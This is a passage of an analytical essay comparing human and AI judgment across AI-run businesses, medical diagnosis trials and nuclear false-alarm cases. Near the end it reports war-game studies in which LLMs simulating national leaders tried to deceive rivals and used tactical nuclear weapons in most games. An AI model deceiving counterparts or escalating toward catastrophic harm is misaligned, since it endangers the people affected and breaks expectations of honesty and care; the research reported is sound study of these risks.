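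Andon Labs, the company that built the shop with Anthropic, has since opened larger businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that people do the physical work in these businesses but make none of the decisions. Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, manages one of them, a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in roughly its first month the café made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that money went toward setting up the café, and Mona arranged the electricity, permits and hiring quite well. But Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. An Andon Labs employee thought this probably happened because earlier orders were no longer in the text available to the model.

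Other mistakes happened because the AI wasn't physically present. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff warned that they would probably explode. The baristas could see the problem because they were in the kitchen, and it took no special skill at judging under uncertainty.

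The company's shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, has an AI manager named Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna was given $100,000, a three-year lease and an instruction to make a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders correctly thought was unlikely. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a local news report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

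Luna also decided that a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts should be fired. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the decision and carried out the dismissal. People therefore kept the final say over the firing, even though the business was meant to have no human decision-makers.

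### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The newest trial comes closest to what Felin and Holweg have in mind, because the models had to think of the businesses as well as run them. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies on 30 November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company had $1,000, a bank account, a website and no human help. The companies could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers and had to deliver whatever they sold within 24 hours.

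All 15 companies lost money. One, a Christmas service called Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177. Another, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89 per company. It won by spending little, and an entrant that did nothing would have beaten it.

An earlier trial by another company had much the same result. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model ran an existing phone app for 24 hours, with orders to grow it as much as possible. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. The cash in its accounts fell from $350 to $250.50. The company liked some of the model's engineering, but the model spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

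These results show that AI cannot yet be relied on to run a small business alone, but they are little evidence of whether people would do better, because no trial gave a person the same money, rules and time. Most people who started a company on a Monday with $1,000 and could not contact anyone would also have lost money by Thursday. New cafés and shops often lose money in their first months. Andon Labs could cheaply settle much of the question by entering 15 people in the next round.

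The AI managers' mistakes are more informative than their losses. The managers forgot what they had bought, gave in to pushy customers and did not know what was in the room. None of these errors came from failing to foresee something that nobody had imagined. A competent shopkeeper would avoid most of them, which gives people a real advantage for now, but better software or a few cameras might prevent them.

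The trials also gave the models little chance to show the kind of originality that Felin and Holweg describe. A business that must deliver within a day has no time for four years of wind tunnel work, and selling funeral programmes doesn't require anyone to reject accepted evidence. It is not known whether AI could form a strange theory about a market, test it patiently and turn out to be right, though most human founders have never done this either.

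## Medical diagnosis, from Watson for Oncology to current systems

IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and then did badly in cancer care. For Gigerenzer, the contrast illustrates the stable-world principle, because a quiz has fixed rules and illness does not. He concludes, according to the summary of his EconTalk podcast interview, *Gerd Gigerenzer on How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, that life-and-death decisions will always need "real, not artificial, brains".

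### Why Watson for Oncology failed

Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for patients already diagnosed with cancer, so it was never much of a test of diagnosis. It could search a huge amount of medical text, but according to a news investigation that Slashdot quotes, its recommendations came instead from a couple of dozen doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who told the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics.

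The medical news site STAT later obtained internal IBM documents that described Watson's advice as "often inaccurate". According to the documents, the errors stemmed from the training, which used a small number of "synthetic" cases (invented patients) and the opinions of a few specialists for each type of cancer. IBM disputed the report, and Fortune (2018) noted that no patients were harmed. According to Advisory Board (2018), Sloan Kettering replied that the unsafe recommendations arose while IBM was testing the system and were not for actual patients.

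Watson was also slow to change. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that one conference presentation changed the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week. Mark Kris, who led the training at Sloan Kettering, said the system could not adapt that quickly because staff had to enter the new literature and cases.

The lung cancer episode supports Gigerenzer, since a sudden change made what Watson had learned out of date. The rest of the story fits his principle less well. Watson for Oncology copied a few specialists' opinions about a few invented patients, so its failure did not come from learning too much from old data. It resembled Goldberg's models of clinicians, but with far fewer cases behind it. Slow updating is also a weak reason to expect the same failure from current systems, because a doctor can give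 an LLM the new guideline to read.

### How a sequential diagnosis test works

Exam questions give all the relevant facts at once, but doctors have to find them. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe a test that Microsoft built from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever, too little oxygen in his blood and an abnormal chest scan. The test then goes as follows:

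1. Ask. The player asks about the patient's history or physical examination. An LLM that holds the full case answers only what the player asked.
2. Order a test. The player names a specific test and gets the result. If the published case does not include that test, the LLM makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would tell the player that the idea was wrong.
3. Pay. Each round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and each test has a price based on an American health system's list.
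4. Revise. The player reconsiders which diseases are likely and decides whether to ask more, test more or stop.
5. Commit. The player gives one final diagnosis. Another LLM compares it with the published one and accepts it if the treatment would be largely the same.

Suppose a doctor asks some questions, orders a $50 blood test, asks more questions and then orders a $600 scan. Each round of questions costs $300, so the total bill is $1,250. The cost keeps players from ordering every test they can think of.

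In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's model o3, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics. It ordered a brain scan and other tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one LLM play five doctors, including one who keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who looks for cheaper tests. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

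A conventional model could have done this only if someone had included a variable for drinking hand sanitizer. The LLM inferred the possibility from the timing of the symptoms, much as a person in a broken-leg case works out the consequences of an unusual fact.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
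| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, but this did not put them at a disadvantage, because the AI systems did slightly better on those than on the full set. They were at a disadvantage because all 21 were generalists and could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues. In the version that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, generalists could consult reference materials. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that they got 36 per cent right and the AI system 83 per cent. Looking things up probably helps, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

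Nobody has yet compared the system with a hospital's generalists and specialists working together, which is how such patients usually get a diagnosis. Nori and colleagues accept that expecting one doctor to master all these cases is unrealistic. But computing cost only about 15 cents per case, whereas few hospitals could assemble a team of specialists for every puzzling patient.

A bigger weakness is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had something harmless, so the test could not measure false alarms. Suppose 10 of a clinic's 10,000 patients have a certain rare disease. A system flags 8 of them, but it also flags 2 per cent of the other patients, which is about 200 people. Only about one in 26 of the flagged patients has the disease, and the rest may go through expensive or painful tests they don't need. A system that does very well on puzzling published cases could therefore do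 badly with patients who have ordinary complaints such as sore throats.

Each published case also has a diagnosis that medicine already knows, so the test doesn't measure whether doctors or AI systems are better at recognizing that a disease is new. Doctors in Los Angeles faced radical uncertainty of that kind in 1981, when they noticed a rare pneumonia in five previously healthy young men. These turned out to be the first reported cases of AIDS, which was not yet on any list of diagnoses.

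### Emergency records with facts missing

Published cases are tidy because doctors wrote them up after learning the answer. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, also used the unedited records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and two experienced doctors suggested diagnoses based on what each record contained at three points in time. Two other doctors scored the suggestions without being told who or what had made them, and could seldom guess.

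| Exact or very close diagnosis | On arrival | After the emergency doctor's examination | On admission to a ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| First doctor | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Second doctor | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

The model led the better doctor by nine patients on arrival and by two on admission. If people were especially good at judging with few facts, the model's lead should have been smaller on arrival than on admission. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

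Two doctors is a small sample, though, and the two scorers gave the same score only 54 per cent of the time. The experiment also did not measure decisions about who needs treatment now and who can go home, which matter more to emergency staff than naming the disease. On a separate set of teaching cases, an early version of o1 was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss.

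In another 2026 study, the AI had to gather the facts itself. The study used old emergency records in a simulated hospital computer system, with patients' answers generated from their discharge summaries. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary whose supplement summarises recent comparisons, reports that the AI system diagnosed 87.8 per cent of 311 cases correctly, against 78.1 per cent for ten doctors. The AI also requested more of the relevant procedures. The cases covered only eight diagnoses, so there was little chance of an unexpected one.

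The same commentary warns that a model can excel at medical exams and still do poorly on SCT-Bench, a set of 750 questions about how new and conflicting information should change a diagnosis. Revising a diagnosis in this way is close to the skill that Gigerenzer thinks people have and machines lack. But SCT-Bench marks each answer by how many experts on a panel chose it, so a model would lose marks for revising a diagnosis better than the experts did.

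In both emergency studies, someone had already seen the patient and written down what seemed important. The AI had to work with missing facts, but it didn't have to question the patient to find them.

### Patients who have to tell their own story

Google's medical chatbot AMIE interviews patients by text. In an earlier trial with actors playing patients in 159 scenarios, its first-choice diagnosis was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for 20 primary care doctors. The doctors were not used to interviewing patients by text, and the actors followed scripts.

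*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE on real patients. At a Boston clinic, 100 adults with an urgent but not life-threatening problem chatted with AMIE in the five days before seeing a clinician. Eight weeks later, three doctors determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE had put the right diagnosis first for 55 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and somewhere on its list for 88. Doctors who did not know which lists came from AMIE rated them about as highly as the clinicians' lists.

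The tie is hard to interpret. The clinicians could examine the patient and had received AMIE's chat and list beforehand, which may have influenced their own list, although 16 of the 60 who returned a survey had not had time to read them. Also, no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the patients, more than half, so the "right answer" for those patients was a clinician's best guess.

The clinicians' treatment plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective than the AI's, but no safer or more appropriate. This is the best evidence in these studies that people still do something better, and it appears only when a real patient is involved. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) also concludes that doctors remain better at weighing treatment options.

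Doctors don't always plan treatment better than AI. On five written cases about what to do next, the early version of o1 scored 89 per cent, while doctors using their normal resources scored 34 per cent. The clinicians may have done better at the clinic because they knew what it could offer and what the patient could manage. If so, much of their advantage came from information AMIE had not been given, and they were in the same position as the hospital doctor who can see a plaster cast. But written cases don't settle the matter in AI's favour. In a test of 31 LLMs on 100 real requests for a specialist's advice, the recommendations were potentially severely harmful in up to 22.2 per cent of cases.

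AMIE was fairly good at getting people to talk. Two patients turned out to want help with something other than the reason on their booking, one with a pregnancy-related matter and one with a mental health problem. The study excluded them because its rules did not allow AMIE to handle either. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one, but spoke to the patient on three occasions, including once to rule out an emergency and once to explain when to seek emergency care.

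Many difficult patients could not take part in the study. Volunteers had to speak English as their main language and use a computer, and the clinic had already filtered out emergencies. A confused man who arrives by ambulance and says only that he feels strange would not have been included. People have a practical advantage with him, because someone must feel his abdomen and phone his daughter. The study doesn't show whether a doctor or an AI would judge his case better once that information had been gathered.

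### Doctors with AI advice

If doctors and AI systems detect different things, they should do better together than either does alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists three trials that scored doctors alone, doctors with an AI model, and the model alone. The last column of the table below shows how much of the gap between the doctors' scores and the model's closed when the doctors could use the model.

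| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 doctors, 6 cases (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Diagnosis, 20 doctors, 302 cases (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Treatment decisions, 92 doctors, 5 cases (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

Doctors using a model never outperformed it, so none of the trials found complementarity. They nearly matched GPT-4 on treatment decisions, but only because GPT-4 was poor at them. The early version of o1 later scored about twice as high on the same five cases. These are old models, and the first and third trials used very few cases, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

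Two researchers who ran the 2024 trial offered the *New York Times* explanations for its results. Rodman said doctors did not listen when the chatbot disagreed with them. His colleague Jonathan Chen said many had treated the chatbot like a search engine, asking it narrow questions, and that only a few realised they could paste in the whole case.

Training can fix the second problem, but the first is harder. In an invented example, a doctor and an AI system disagree on 20 of 100 patients, and the AI is right about 15 of these and the doctor about 5. A doctor who always defers to the AI gets 15 right. One who defers at random half the time gets an average of 10. One who overrules the AI on only three patients, rightly on two and wrongly on one, gets 16. As with overrides of a risk score, the doctor improves on the AI only if the correct overrides outnumber the mistaken ones.

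Newer studies also show modest benefits. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports a meta-analysis in which LLMs improved doctors' accuracy by much less than the industry's publicity suggests. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time without making them more accurate. Microsoft plans to test its system by comparing its recommendations with those of doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026).

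### A trial in Kenyan clinics

The most realistic trial so far took place at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, provide most of the care there. Penda had earlier built decision trees for common conditions into its record system, similar to the three-question rule for heart patients in Michigan. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a 2025 paper on Penda's AI tool, reports that the decision trees and other improvements made at the same time had a large effect. But the decision trees could not cover the variety of patients' problems.

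The AI tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the clinical officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious the problems it detects are, and the officer decides whether to act on it. In the 2025 study, officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial published in summer 2026, then measured patient outcomes. It covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, 52 with the tool and 51 using the same record system without it. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. According to ReachMD, the rates were 2.2 per cent with the tool and 2.0 per cent without. Reviewers who did not know which officers had the tool still found better notes, more appropriate diagnoses and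 sounder treatment plans among those who did, according to epocrates.

The better decisions did not lead to measurably better health, but about 98 per cent of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so there was little room for improvement. Many common illnesses go away whatever the clinician does. The trial was also too small to rule out that the tool prevented a fifth of the failures or caused a few extra ones. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 100 failures, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of half a percentage point.

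Two weeks is also a short time for harm from a missed diagnosis to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinician at Penda, would have sent a child home if AI Consult had not raised an alert. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment, and the child may need surgery. Missing an illness like that might cause no visible harm for months, in which case the visit would have counted as a success in the trial.

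The trial cannot show whether the officers' freedom to ignore the alerts helped or hurt, because no group of patients had AI without a clinical officer. To find out, researchers would need to compare officers who may overrule the tool with officers who must follow it or ask a senior doctor, and follow the patients for much longer than two weeks.

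## Two false alarms of attack, 1983 and 1988

A clinician who ignores an AI system's alert usually has another explanation for the patient's symptoms. Many defenders of human judgment think that finding such explanations is what people do best when nobody can calculate the odds. In this process, called narrative sensemaking, people ask what is going on, build a story that explains the facts, and change the story when it stops fitting. The publisher of Kay and King's *Radical Uncertainty* says the limits of certainty "demonstrate the power of human judgment over artificial intelligence".

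In two military emergencies in the 1980s, officers had only minutes to decide whether an attack was under way. In 1983, a Soviet officer's understanding of the situation led him to reject a faulty computer warning. In 1988, an American crew's misunderstanding of the situation led them to misread correct data and shoot down an airliner with 290 people on board.

### Reference narratives and the bin Laden raid

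Kay and King recommend starting with the question "What is going on here?" In a summary of their book, King credits the question to the strategy scholar Richard Rumelt. The answer is a "reference narrative", a story about the present and the expected future that people can plan around. In its introduction to an interview with Kay, the BCG Henderson Institute describes the method as developing such narratives and critically challenging them. In a reader's review, *Well-argued but not particularly deep*, Wopperer quotes the book's advice to act on a narrative while staying open to "the possibility that this narrative is false".

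Kay and King's best-known example is the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan. In spring 2011, President Barack Obama met his security advisers to discuss whether bin Laden was there. The leader of the CIA team was 95 per cent certain, most of the others said about 80 per cent, and some said 40 or even 30. Obama concluded, "This is 50-50." Kay argues in *The Point Of Probabilities* that Obama meant only that he had to decide without knowing, not that the probability was 0.5. Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". But Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, think he concluded that the odds were about even, and his words allow either reading.

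The advisers gave percentages because American agencies had tightened their procedures after the invasion of Iraq, where nobody found the expected weapons of mass destruction. Kay and King blame the failures in Iraq on a prevailing narrative that people did not challenge enough. By their own account, then, the percentages were meant to solve a problem that a bad narrative had caused.

Chivers (2020), in *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty*, thinks Kay and King are wrong to give up on numbers. Pakistan has about 32 million households, so if bin Laden was in the country, a house picked at random had about a 1 in 32 million chance of being his. An analyst can raise that figure in response to evidence such as sightings or suspicious deliveries. Forecasters can also allow for surprises, as superforecasters did when they gave a 3 per cent chance to "someone else or another outcome" in a Bolivian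 election. Chivers adds that people who say only that something is "likely" can never be proved wrong.

A number would have helped Obama in one way. Suppose that finding bin Laden was worth b and that raiding the wrong house would cost c. If p is the probability that he was there, the raid was worthwhile when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c)

If b was twice c, the threshold was one third. Both 40 per cent and 95 per cent are above that, so advisers who gave either figure should have given the same advice, and most of their disagreement didn't matter.

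Someone still had to estimate b and c, which meant imagining how Pakistan would react or what would happen if a helicopter crashed. Whether bin Laden was in the house was ambiguous, but the radical uncertainty was mostly about what would follow. A story is more useful than a percentage for thinking about that.

### Conviction Narrative Theory

Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2022), in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, set out how people might decide by means of stories instead of probabilities. One of their examples is a widow who wakes to a strange noise at night. She goes through up to four processes:

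1. Explanation. She compares stories that could account for the noise, such as a burglar or a cat, using a few clues such as the time and the type of sound. She adopts the one that feels right.
2. Simulation. She runs that story forward. If there is a burglar, ignoring him means losing her possessions, and confronting him could mean a violent attack, but she might scare him off with a baseball bat.
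3. Emotional evaluation. She chooses according to how each imagined future makes her feel. The feeling also helps her stick to her choice as she walks towards the noise.
4. Communication. People pass on parts of their stories to justify, persuade and coordinate. The widow's ideas about burglars probably came from other people in the first place.

Under standard decision theory, the burglar outside should calculate the expected value of the burglary. If he gives a 0.2 chance to being caught, worth −8 to him, and a 0.8 chance to getting away, worth +3, the expected value is 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = +0.8, so he should go ahead. Johnson and colleagues object that in real life he has no good way to arrive at those numbers.

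In *Narrative thought and decision-making*, Dominey relates the theory to the psychologist Jerome Bruner's distinction between logical thought, which aims at truth, and narrative thought, which gives events meaning. The distinction suggests a weakness, since a story can make sense and still be false. Johnson and colleagues say that people typically imagine only one future for each choice. In another commentary on the theory, Enz and Tamir cite experiments in which imagining an event, such as catching a disease, made people think it was more likely to happen. Imagining one future can also make the alternatives harder to think of.

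Jurors show a similar weakness. In experiments by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors explained their verdicts with stories about what the people involved had intended and done. When the researchers presented the same evidence in a scrambled order, which made a coherent story harder to build, the verdicts changed greatly.

Gigerenzer, commenting on the theory, says people can use a heuristic to choose a narrative, as when the widow uses a clue or two to choose between the burglar and the cat. He counts her case as ambiguity, not radical uncertainty. Larger narratives can also lead people to choose particular heuristics. In Max Weber's account of early capitalism, Protestants who believed that God had already chosen whom to save looked for signs of it in their own hard work, so they followed the rule of working hard and reinvesting the money. Workers with a more traditional outlook stopped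 once they had earned enough, so many of them worked fewer hours when employers raised hourly pay at harvest time.

Gigerenzer also suggests that people may learn a heuristic by imitation and make up the story afterwards. If so, an officer's later account of a decision may not reveal how he made it.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when a siren sounded and a screen lit up with the word "launch". According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), an interview with him, the system soon showed five American missiles and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but Petrov reported a false alarm.

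*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) offers a likely explanation. The satellite looked at the American missile fields from a very low angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds could then reflect sunlight at the satellite, and the glare would resemble the hot gases from a missile. As different clouds reflected the light, the computer counted more launches.

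*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) summarises the reasons Petrov later gave for his decision. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, and that a real one would involve far more than a few missiles. The satellite system was new, and false alarms were known to happen. The crew had looked at the satellite's pictures and seen no launch.

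Petrov also told the Associated Press that ground radar had not confirmed the attack (*32 years ago, this man saved the world*, The Times of Israel, 2015). That was much weaker evidence, because the radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 for the satellites. Even in a real attack, they would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that Petrov decided in under five minutes.

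His better reasons fit into a short calculation with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any one night was 1 in 10,000, and only 1 attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles. Suppose also that the new system produced a false alarm of this size on 1 night in 1,000. The odds of an attack against a false alarm were then

(1/10,000 × 1/50) : 1/1,000 = 1 : 500

If the screen had shown hundreds of missiles, and false alarms of that size happened on only 1 night in 100,000, the odds would have been nearly 10 to 1 in favour of an attack. Petrov was much less certain than 500 to 1. Like Obama, he put the odds at 50-50, and told the reporter David Hoffman, "I had a funny feeling in my gut."

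According to Podvig, the alarm apparently went up the whole chain of command automatically, and Petrov added his assessment that it was false. In the popular version, Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the warning from his superiors. Soviet plans also relied on retaliating after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In response to a satellite warning, the leadership would at most have sent a preliminary command, which makes it possible to transmit a launch order but does not launch anything. Podvig thinks others would probably have recognised the alarm as false, and that a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely". Petrov's judgment was still good, and he could not have been sure what the others would do.

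### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Both airliners and military aircraft used the airport at Bandar Abbas. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing everyone on board.

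The crew had reasons to expect an attack. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. The crew also had intelligence reports of Iranian F-14s at Bandar Abbas. As the airliner approached, a sailor briefly picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft at the airport, and linked it to Flight 655.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined data from the ship's Aegis combat system, which showed that Flight 655 had climbed steadily along a civilian air route and transmitted a civilian code. Yet a sailor following it on his screen had called out that it was descending, and others came to believe this too. In his 1988 report, Fogarty blamed stress and "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between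 first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, but it had not answered the ship's radio warnings.

The inquiry's explanation may be incomplete. Kristen Dotterway's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), points to the track numbers that identify aircraft on the screens. The linked ships' computers had given the airliner a new number and reused its old one for a distant American aircraft, which was descending. A sailor who looked up the old number would have read correct data about the wrong plane. The large displays also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so sailors had to compare successive readings on a small screen. If Dotterway is right, the machine's design deserves more of the blame, but the expectation of an attack would still help explain why nobody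 caught the mistake.

In another paper, on foresight in foreign policy, Friedman and Zeckhauser propose judging leaders against rivals who had similar information. Rogers did badly by this standard. The frigate USS Sides was nearby, following the same aircraft, and its commander, David Carlson, decided the aircraft was not a threat, partly because his crew detected no fighter radar and F-14s were not known for attacking ships. But Carlson was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

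Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both used the ability to form a story about how an attack would begin, and both trusted their story over the machine. Petrov's story agreed with the usual situation, in which nobody is starting a nuclear war, but the crew's story led them away from the usual explanation for an aircraft near a busy airport, which is that an airliner has taken off. Petrov could also wait more safely, since other command centres would check the warning, while Rogers thought his ship might be hit within a minute or two.

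Conviction Narrative Theory describes both decisions equally well. The crew explained the blip as a fighter, imagined it attacking and acted on their fear. The theory may be right about how people decide under pressure, but it does little to help them know beforehand which stories to trust.

### The alarms that people remember

The cases of Petrov and the Vincennes were chosen for their dramatic endings, so they can't show how often people get such decisions right. People cite Petrov as an example of good judgment because he was right, and nobody would do so if he had dismissed a real attack. The Vincennes is famous because its crew was wrong, and there is no well-known case of a crew that misread its screens and held its fire.

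A longer list of false alarms helps a little. In 1979, a simulation of a Soviet attack got into the live American warning system. The Arms Control Association recounts that computers showed 2,200 missiles, and that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from advising President Jimmy Carter to retaliate when he learned that the alarm was false. Petrov's argument that a real attack would be larger would not have helped Brzezinski. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the defence secretary told Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control.

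Podvig describes similar Soviet incidents. In 1978, the commander of a radar unit ran training data while showing his equipment to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. Every higher command centre received a warning of a Chinese missile attack, and one of them cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. One obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake.

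People rejected the false alarm in nearly all these cases. But there has never been a real nuclear missile attack, so an officer who called every alarm false would have a perfect record. These cases are evidence that people can resist a false warning, but we can't tell from them whether people would recognise a real one.

### When to trust an intuition

Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied firefighters, began with opposite views of expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The setting must be regular enough to offer reliable clues, and the person must have had a long time to learn them from quick, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters and nurses can meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts can't.

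A setting can meet the first condition and still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein gave poker and warfare as examples, because good players and commanders can learn to read clues that improve their chances without knowing what will happen. They also warned that feeling confident is a poor sign of being right. The Uncertainty Project's *The role of conviction and narrative in decision making* notes that Klein was more willing than Kahneman to accept overconfidence in settings with reliable clues, such as medicine.

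Petrov met the conditions for only part of his judgment. Neither he nor anyone else had ever seen an American first strike, so he had no feedback on what one would look like. His argument that it would be large has to be judged on its logic, which is fairly good. He had a better chance to learn how the satellites malfunctioned, and Podvig reports that operators widely regarded the warning systems as unreliable. His gut feeling therefore deserves more trust on whether the satellites had malfunctioned than on how the Americans would attack. The crew of the Vincennes had trained for air attacks, but they had not repeatedly practiced telling an airliner from a fighter during a gun battle, with someone correcting each mistake.

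The two conditions reinforce the earlier worry about relying on intuition in new situations. People can still reason about such situations, as Petrov did, but they should then be able to state their reasons and let others check them.

### Whether an LLM could do the same

The Soviet computer could not consider what made Petrov suspicious, because it had no data on politics, military strategy or its own short history. As in a broken-leg case, an LLM could use such facts if someone described them. It can also list a dozen explanations for five bright spots when a frightened person might think of one. Dominey and his colleagues took a small step toward using people's descriptions with a robot that combines what it perceives with what people tell it, and uses the resulting model to interpret new situations.

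On the Vincennes, a simpler program that announced "climbing" whenever the aircraft's recorded altitude rose would have contradicted the sailor's report, though a captain expecting an attack might not have believed the program.

An LLM's opinion of Petrov's alarm would show little about its judgement, because its training data certainly includes accounts of the event. Researchers need events that are new to the models. *Black Swan* (Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) used videos in which something unexpected happens. In one task, an AI model was given the beginning and end of a video and had to work out what had happened in between. In another, it was given more of the video and had to decide whether an earlier explanation still held. People outperformed the models by as much as 32 per cent.

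This is direct evidence of a human advantage at forming and revising explanations, but it is dated. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long since overtaken. Part of the gap may have come from the models' trouble recognizing what was in the videos rather than from drawing the wrong conclusions.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), the best comparison of LLMs with people in a crisis, is older still. In it, 214 national security experts played teams of American decision-makers in a fictional confrontation with China, and LLMs simulated such teams. The experts and the LLMs made broadly similar choices, but the LLMs could be more aggressive. When the LLMs simulated a discussion among the players, the players agreed with each other too readily. Telling the LLMs that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made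 no significant difference. A team that agrees so readily would be bad at the critical challenge that Kay and King consider essential.

Newer models reason better about their opponents without being more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models thought at length about what the other side believed and tried to deceive it. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the 21 games, and no model chose to give in. The results are alarming, but no people played the same game for comparison, and people also take risks in a game that they would never take in a real war.

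Neither experiment reproduces Petrov's problem, because the players know the crisis is real and have to choose a response, whereas Petrov had to work out whether an attack was happening. The experts' choices also can't be used to measure accuracy, because nobody knows how the fictional crisis would have ended.

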